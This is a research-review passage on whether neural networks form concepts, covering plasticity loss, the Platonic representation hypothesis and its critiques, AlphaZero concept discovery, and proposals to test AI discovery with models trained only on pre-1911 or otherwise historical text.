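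Models seem to make little use of the grid in other tasks, whatever produces it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026) gave four open models a random walk, followed by examples of a simple rule such as "go two places down the grid", and asked them to apply the rule to a new word. The models scored only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid, although their activations contained the grid. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule itself explains only part of the failure.

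Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, models from 2025 that write out their reasoning. These did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models they checked scored almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid.

The activations do change in these experiments, but a pattern isn't yet a concept in this report's sense if the model can't apply it to a new task. The models could reuse a set of coordinates given in the prompt, but they mostly couldn't reuse the pattern they had picked up from the walk.

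### When training makes a network worse at learning

More training or more examples can bring new structure, but training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, an effect known as loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, was a co-author.

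"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" reports an experiment in which networks learned a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 categories of photograph, such as cats and houses. A network learned each task from 1,200 photographs, was tested on 200 others, and kept its weights when it moved on to the next pair. Networks that scored up to 88% on early tasks did about as badly as a linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th, even though the tasks didn't get harder on average.

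Each test covered only the task the network had just learned, so this is different from the better-known problem of forgetting old tasks. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on five categories of image, then added five more at a time while still training it on the old ones. Its early training helped at first, but after 40 categories it began to fall behind a network trained from scratch on the same images. With all 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower.

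The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, even when the task never changed. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk over its first 3 million or so training steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt.

In the failing networks, many units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. If a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the sum is negative for every input, a small change to its incoming weights doesn't affect the output, so training doesn't update those weights. The remaining units had also become more alike. The architecture hasn't changed, so the network can still represent every function it could at the start, but training can no longer reach many of them.

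Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restarting a few of the least useful units:

1. Estimate each unit's usefulness from its recent activity and the size of its outgoing weights.
2. Give the least useful unit new random incoming weights.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. Protect the new unit from replacement for a while, so that it has time to become useful.

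In the experiment with 100 categories, this method replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. The network kept its ability to learn, and almost none of its units went dormant. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases. The researchers conclude that loss of plasticity isn't inherent in deep networks. Their results support this, since the same architectures kept learning under a different training method.

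The precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). *FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs besides dormant units, including weights that grow and activations that vary in fewer directions. It also notes that linear networks don't lose plasticity, so the theory of Saxe and colleagues can't explain the effect. In reinforcement learning, one cause may be that a network's estimates of future reward grow out of control. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on very large target values is particularly damaging.

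*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) criticises most remedies for modifying the network without explaining why it stopped learning. One such remedy, ReGraMa, also restarts units, but chooses them by how much training is still changing them instead of by how active they are. This seems sensible, because a unit can be active and still have stopped learning.

There is less evidence about language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes earlier work that found severe plasticity loss in a GPT-style model with fewer than a million weights, trained on artificial text. Another study found the effect in a single-layer language model. Neither result is much evidence of what happens in a model with billions of weights trained on ordinary text.

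Most of these experiments also switch tasks abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. Adding intermediate tasks to an abrupt change also reduced the loss. A network that fails after 2,000 unrelated tasks might therefore do much better with the same amount of new material if each task resembled the one before.

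## Do different architectures arrive at the same concepts?

Researchers can study how architecture influences a network's concepts by comparing trained networks with different designs. If architecture dictated the concepts, these networks should learn different ones, whereas if the world dictated them, design shouldn't matter much as long as each network learns enough about the same world. However, networks may also agree because their training data is similar.

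Researchers can compare two networks through model stitching. They run a picture through the early layers of one network, pass the result through a simple learned conversion, and feed it into the later layers of the other. If the hybrid works, the two networks hold compatible information at the join. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that a network trained on the photographs in ImageNet was compatible in this way with one trained on photographs of places, though early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Early layers in vision networks mostly detect simple patterns such as edges, so this is better evidence for shared edge detectors than for shared concepts.

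### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The paper takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the world outside, and it compares those shadows to a network's training data.

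Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one represents similarly, because the seventh unit in one network doesn't correspond to the seventh in another. They used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar activations in a language model. The pair's score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose own captions are among the ten captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. Two unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

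Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models better. But the highest scores between language and vision models were about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

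They offer three reasons for convergence:

1. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer to choose from.
2. A larger model has a larger hypothesis space, which is more likely to include the best representation.
3. Networks prefer simple solutions, and larger networks may prefer them more strongly.

The third reason concerns the networks' shared inductive bias, not the world. If networks agree because they all prefer simple functions, a learner with different preferences might form different concepts from the same experience.

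Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world, where each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same one. Some networks learn to measure the similarity of two observations, *a* and *b*, by how often they occur together compared with chance:

similarity = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up 10% of observations. By chance, a pair of nearby observations would be rain and then an umbrella 1% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, the similarity of rain and umbrellas is log 5, or about 1.6. In the idealised world, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so both kinds of data give the same similarities.

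*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It also notes that the proof relies on this one-to-one assumption. Real pictures and sentences don't satisfy it. Huh and colleagues concede this, giving the example that no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Is the agreement real?

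Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers give 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Some measures also rise with the number of units in a layer, even for unrelated representations.

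To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures were no longer paired with their own captions, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. They counted only the part of the real score above a threshold set by the shuffled scores. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a score of 0.16 becomes (0.16 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.14.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that use all the numerical similarities at once. The networks' nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the distances between neighbours didn't match. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on which items are close to each other.

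In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changed two things at once. The local measure compared which items are neighbours, while the global ones compared numerical similarities among all the items. So they devised a global measure that does not compare numerical distances. For each model, they connected all the items into a single network using the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew as models became more capable, even after correction.

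The agreement weakened when You and colleagues required shared links to have matching lengths, partly because their requirement was strict. At their middle setting, a link loses half its value if its two lengths differ by 0.7%. Their global measure also partly reflects local structure, because the shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of its links.

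*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It tested whether models still agree on which items are similar when there are more items to choose from. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. A picture of a car now had much closer neighbours, but the vision model's nearest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on larger collections.

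A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million pairs. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed about the same regardless of the collection's size. Ten items are about 1% of the original 1,024, so they argue that earlier studies measured only coarse agreement. They include in this the "local" agreement that survived Gröger's correction.

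They also used 55 language models to check whether alignment is still rising. Models stronger than those in the 2024 study didn't follow its trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, and their alignment with vision seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting text. Longer captions raised alignment, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

Coarse agreement matters most for shared concepts, because two people can share the concept *car* while disagreeing about which cars are most alike. But similar neighbours don't show that either network uses the category in prediction or reasoning. We also learn little about architecture from the comparison, because the main vision model and the language models are all transformers. The gap between them more likely comes from the difference between pictures and text.

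### Translation without a dictionary

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce incompatible lists. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both. This should be possible only if the two sets of embeddings have much the same shape.

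The program converts embeddings from both models into a shared format and then into either model's own format. Its training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

1. A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, can't do so.
2. An embedding converted into the shared format and back to its own model's format comes out unchanged.
3. An embedding translated into the other model's format and back also comes out unchanged.
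4. Passages that were close together before translation stay close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated new embeddings and checked how often the closest embedding in the target model belonged to the same passage. There were 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia passages and medical records, and 800 for the tweets. The table shows the results for three pairs of models.

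| Translation | Wikipedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella were developed from the same earlier network, and their embeddings matched perfectly even without translation. Pairs developed from different networks are therefore a better test of whether different architectures arrive at the same concepts. On Wikipedia passages, translated embeddings from these pairs matched correctly 82% to 100% of the time, while untranslated embeddings almost never did.

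Training was unreliable for unrelated models. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The main results come from the best of several runs. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the two models but 1% with 10,000. For translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%.

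Jha and colleagues say that translations preserve the meaning of medical terms absent from vec2vec's training data, and they take this as evidence of a universal representation. The low scores on medical records make that claim too strong. Still, chance can't explain 99% accuracy among 8,192 candidates, so the models must arrange ordinary text in very similar ways. But all the models are transformers, and Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data.

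### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a closer comparison, because researchers can work out the method each one uses. In the previous section, Nanda and colleagues' transformer did modular addition by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock method. They trained similar one-layer transformers on a clock with 59 hours, and found that some used another method, which they named the pizza:

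1. Place both numbers on a circle, as in the clock method.
2. Find the point halfway between them.
3. Work out which line through the centre is closest to that point. Each line stands for one answer.

On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the center, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, since 7 + 9 = 16 and 16 − 12 = 4, and both halfway points are on the line that joins 2 and 8. Each sum has its own line like this, and the areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of pizza.

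The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both halfway points are at the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but some are close enough to cause errors, so the networks combine several circles. A pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right when the researchers left it with only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

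Whether a network used the clock or the pizza method depended on attention. The clock method has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where every position gets the same fixed weight, to 1, where attention works normally. As they increased it, networks switched sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

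All the networks in this comparison answered every test question correctly, so their accuracy didn't reveal the difference. Many other networks didn't arrange the numbers in clear circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers formed clear circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one more abstract method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a group, and only one number is in both groups. Similarly, each of a network's circles narrows the answer down to a group of likely candidates, and a few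 circles together make one answer clearly the most likely. The researchers found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention.

Their account predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their experimental results matched this prediction. But the number also depended on the architecture. The simplest networks without attention learned every possible circle, which would be 29 for a 59-hour clock. Networks with an extra layer, or a learned representation of each number, needed far fewer.

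Whether these networks have the same concepts depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. Clock and pizza networks both represent a number by its position on a circle, but they use that position differently. Since this report defines a concept as a representation, the two methods are a weaker example of different concepts than they first seem. Networks that place numbers along a line may be a better example, but Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

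### Agreement with people

Comparisons between language models and people show a pattern like the one Koepke and colleagues found between text and pictures. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that language models match broad human categories but not finer judgements of typicality. For example, a model can classify both robins and penguins as birds without reflecting most people's view that robins are more typical.

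Shani and colleagues studied how people and models simplify what they take in. Someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only a big scary dog near some children. The researchers caution that their measures are a proxy and don't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

Even the broad agreement isn't surprising, because people write the text that language models learn from, and people decide what to photograph and how to describe it. Two networks might both learn the category *dog* because people sort animals that way, even if another way of sorting them would predict the world just as well. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree at the level of categories.

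The same problem affects one of Huh and colleagues' best examples. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and by how often their names occur together in text. The two arrangements were similar, and both resembled human colour perception. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and the people who wrote the text have the same receptors. A bee, which can see ultraviolet, would probably need a different arrangement.

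Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, either of which could make models more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all the alignment. For instance, two almost identical photographs will have neighbouring representations in nearly any network, even an untrained one.

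*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. Gröger's correction accounts for chance matches, but it can't remove patterns that arise because people produced both sets of data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also describes a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This version fits the evidence better, since people generate much of what the models observe.

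Planetary orbits are a better test of whether the world determines which concepts a learner forms, because people didn't choose how planets move. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks tended to learn either Newton's force or Kepler's ellipses depending on the length of the context window, so the world alone didn't determine their concepts. The theory of natural latents, discussed later in connection with goals, is an attempt to identify the conditions under which different learners must share a concept.

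## Can a trained system form concepts that its human sources lacked?

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so any chess concepts it has beyond what its designers built in came from its own training. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. The probes were accurate for many of these concepts, although nothing in the training rewarded human-like play. Language and vision models may agree because people produced the data for both, but human data can't explain why AlphaZero's concepts overlap with ours. The overlap more likely exists because AlphaZero and human players play the same game.

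To find chess concepts that people lack, researchers needed a method that, unlike a probe, doesn't start from human labels.

### Searching for chess concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's own preferences. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of weights, one for each unit in a layer. The weighted sum of the layer's activations gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

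The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero's tree search preferred in a position with others it rejected, and looked for a direction that scored higher on the preferred one at every move. For example, suppose three units have activations of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred continuation, and 2, 3 and 4 in a rejected one. A direction with a weight of 1 on the second unit and 0 on the others scores 5 on the preferred continuation and 3 on the rejected one, so it qualifies. Many directions usually qualify, and the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero.

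Most of the directions they found were either familiar or useful in only one position, so they applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
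2. **Novelty.** They ran AlphaZero's games and human grandmasters' games through the network and recorded the activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 would pass both. The researchers also chose positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, to find concepts it learned near the end of its training.

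Neither filter quite does what its name suggests. The copies trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. The concept's positions may have taught chess better in general, so the improvement doesn't show that a copy learned one particular concept. The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but rarely play it. The difference between the two sets of games was also fairly small. In one of the layers the researchers chose, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human games in 7,857, a difference of about 5%.

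### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move.

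| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. But all four had received the teaching, so there was no control group to show how much they would have gained from studying other strong AlphaZero moves. The researchers made that comparison only for the computer student. They acknowledge that the examples may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although they think players this strong already do that.

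The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. However, the grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Results this mixed imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but the study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary.

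### What was new about them?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. White later gave up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and continued to develop. White stood better because the pawn on h6 left Black's king exposed, and would have been losing if the pawn had not moved.

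In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. He or she solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

It's hard to say what these two positions have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept is to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term aims, but they warn that this may not capture it. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but how AlphaZero combines these ideas and when it uses them are new. The concept therefore belongs to the second grade of novelty, or to the third if the whole combination works as a single unit in AlphaZero. It doesn't belong to the fourth, because chess players could already describe any sequence of moves.

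Schut and colleagues reply that any description in words will resemble known ideas, because the words come from people, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. This is a fair point, but it makes their claim hard to check. The teaching experiments suggest that the selected positions share something learnable. To show that AlphaZero uses the direction itself, researchers would need to intervene on the activations.

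### Variables that nobody had named

In a similar case from physics, a network found variables of its own. State variables are the quantities that together describe a system's present condition. A swinging pendulum has two, its angle and how fast that angle is changing. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen and colleagues, 2021 preprint, published 2022) points out that electromagnetism, fluid dynamics and quantum mechanics each needed their own state variables before anyone could write down their laws.

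The vast majority of programs that discover equations rely on people to supply the variables, such as position and velocity, according to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a survey of the field. Chen and colleagues gave their program only video. It estimated how many variables it needed to describe the state of the filmed system, then found a set of that many. These variables predicted the system's behaviour well but didn't match the standard quantities in physics.

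This mismatch isn't surprising, because state variables are never unique. Suppose a pendulum's angle is 0.3 radians and is increasing at 0.1 radians per second. A network could store the sum of those numbers, 0.4, and their difference, 0.2. Half the sum of the stored numbers gives back the angle, 0.3, and half their difference gives back the speed, 0.1. The new pair contains the same information and supports the same predictions, even though neither number has a name.

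A network can produce unfamiliar variables without discovering anything about a pendulum that physicists don't know. Physicists prefer angle and speed because each can be measured separately and both also apply to wheels, doors and planets. The sum of an angle and a speed depends on the units, so measuring time in minutes would give a different mixture. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) notes that choosing a suitable set of state variables remains a fundamental challenge, even though methods for finding equations have improved greatly.

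The philosopher of science Florian Boge has proposed the term "functional concept proxies" for structures inside a network that sometimes give it abilities like those that concepts give people. The term is useful because it describes what a structure does, whether or not anyone has named it, and leaves open whether the network has concepts in the full human sense. This report's definition of a concept doesn't require a name either, but the network must be able to reuse the representation. A variable that predicts only the next frames of one kind of film hasn't yet met that standard. A good test would be to change the pendulum's length or colour and see whether the network can still use the same variable.

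AlphaZero's directions come somewhat closer, since each applies to many chess positions and the lessons drawn from them carried over to new positions. But the networks had a great deal of direct evidence from the pendulum and the chess games. Scientists also form concepts of things they can't see, sometimes before they have much evidence for them.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

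In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of whether AI can form concepts that its human sources lacked. Researchers would train a model on text written up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The theory describes gravity as the curvature of space and time rather than a force between bodies. Because the training text would predate the theory, the model couldn't succeed by recalling it.

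The choice of year matters a great deal. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) dates Einstein's decisive idea to 1907, when he realised that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity, and that acceleration mimics gravity. The table compares the proposed test with three existing models trained on old text.

| Text ends | Model or proposal | What physicists could have read by then |
|---|---|---|
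| 1900 | GPT-1900 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, experiments that failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, and an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit |
| 1911 | Hassabis's test | Also special relativity (1905) and Einstein's idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent (1907) |
| 1913 | TypewriterLM | Also Einstein's theory of unchanging gravitational fields (1912) and his first draft of the full theory (1913) |
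| 1930 | Talkie | Also general relativity itself |

The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could include Einstein's own statement of the central idea. The model would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein several more years, but it would already have the starting point. A 1900 cutoff would make the test much harder. Talkie's cutoff is too late for a test of relativity, but researchers could test the model on later discoveries, such as nuclear fission in 1938.

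### Models trained on old text

To run this test, researchers have to train a new model from scratch, using only old text. Prompting a current model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion parameters (weights), on text from before 1900. Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word pieces) of English from before 1930. Its training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Yakura and colleagues report that Talkie's makers used conventional text-recognition software to read the scanned pages because newer AI systems can insert modern facts into old documents.

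*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The text came to 54 billion tokens, and the model went through it about 2.6 times. Nearly 98% of it came from digitised books in Harvard's library. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, made up only 0.13%, though many of the books were also about science. Einstein published his early work on gravity in German, so an English collection probably contains little of it.

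Modern information can leak into such a collection when, for example, libraries stamp old books and add catalogue entries, or websites leave their addresses in the text. Luo and colleagues removed as much of this as they could, but admit they can't guarantee that nothing remains. They cite a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie correctly named who was US president in 1936, six years after its cutoff.

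Later knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to answer questions, because present-day people or models usually write the example answers. Luo and colleagues instead built a set of 1,000 answers from documents written before 1913. Each answer could contain only words from its source document and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions, but human reviewers checked them for later knowledge.

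A check of the cutoffs measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed about the same across the centuries. This shows that the cutoffs work on the whole. The check couldn't rule out a stray footnote about curved space in the training data, which might be enough to invalidate a relativity test.

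### What a small model's answer can show

The historical models are also weak. Luo and colleagues tested them and two models trained on modern text on multiple-choice questions about school science. Guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
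| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the questions use modern language and sometimes require modern knowledge. Still, we would learn almost nothing about machine discovery from GPT-1900's failure to find relativity, since it can't reliably answer questions written for schoolchildren.

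Making these models much stronger would be difficult because surviving text is limited. Even Talkie's collection is far smaller than those used for current large models. The same shortage would limit Hassabis's test, so a success would be far more informative than a failure.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found another limitation. It tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, such as what sentence was missing from a passage or what a particular kind of writer might have said. When a model only had to give the real historical answer a higher probability than the alternatives, the historical model Talkie did best. On questions with a missing passage, it chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones couldn't compete with commercial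 models. This second ability matters more for scientific discovery, which requires a model to produce an idea.

Commercial reasoning models could usually recognise their own poor answers as poor when those answers appeared as options in a multiple-choice test. In Popper's terms, the models were better at criticism than at conjecture, at least when imitating historical writers.

A small model can look more inventive than it is if the researcher gives it hints. Suppose the researcher describes a closed elevator accelerating through space and asks whether a passenger could tell this from standing on Earth. The question practically gives away the answer "no", which Newton's mechanics already implies for falling objects. Einstein had to think of the elevator himself, recognise its importance and extend the conclusion to light and clocks.

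Showing a model the results of famous experiments also gives it a hint, even if nobody mentions the theory. A physicist in 1900 faced thousands of results and didn't know which would matter. A researcher who picks out the three or four that led to relativity has already solved much of the problem for the model. Apparent insight can also turn up by chance if someone looks through enough answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a sentence that sounds like relativity, about ten out of 1,000 answers will contain one.

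A fairer test would fix the questions in advance, mix the important experiments with others that led nowhere, and count every answer. It should also require the model to use its idea. A model that states that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and then works out that light should bend near the sun, has much more of the concept than one that only states the equivalence.

### Induction, deduction and abduction

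Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that no current language model would pass. His argument relies on three kinds of inference that Charles Peirce distinguished. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

| Inference | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
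| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from this bag |

Deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, while induction and abduction can go wrong. Abduction proposes an explanation, and the beans in Peirce's example might have come from somewhere else. Peirce later described abduction more generally as observing something surprising, seeing that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and concluding that the hypothesis is worth taking seriously.

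In the beans example, the reasoner already knows about the bag. Zahavy widens the definition of abduction to include producing a new rule, which he thinks language models can't do. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they can do the ordinary kind, such as matching symptoms to a known disease. The harder kind, which he calls manipulative abduction, involves inventing an explanation for which no words exist yet.

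His argument about Einstein works by elimination:

1. Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little data that Newton's theory failed to fit. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it. Astronomers knew of one anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet that they named Vulcan.
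2. He couldn't have reached it by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms and he had to find new ones.
3. He must therefore have used abduction. He did so by imagining physical situations, and language models have no physical experience to draw on.

Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly have done the deductive part. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law when gravity is weak. They lost about two years to this mistake. A program that systematically checked combinations of assumptions might have found it sooner.

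### Was there really no error to learn from?

The first step of Zahavy's argument is partly right. AI systems have rediscovered conservation laws and equations from plentiful data, but nobody had much data that contradicted Newton. A program that looked for the shortest summary of the observations might have added an extra planet, Vulcan, as astronomers did, because that is simpler than a new geometry.

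But a learner can try to reduce contradictions between its theories as well as errors in its predictions. In Newton's theory, a change in the sun's position would affect the earth's motion immediately, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so the two theories contradict each other however well each fits its own data. Zahavy himself says that an AI searching the scientific literature could notice contradictions of this kind. A system that tried to make its theories consistent would have had a reason to replace Newton's.

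Zahavy answers that you can notice a contradiction without knowing how to fix it. That is true, but abduction doesn't provide the fix either. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that in Peirce's later description of abduction, the hypothesis already appears in the premises. The description therefore explains when a hypothesis deserves attention, but not where it came from. Fodor raised much the same problem about learning.

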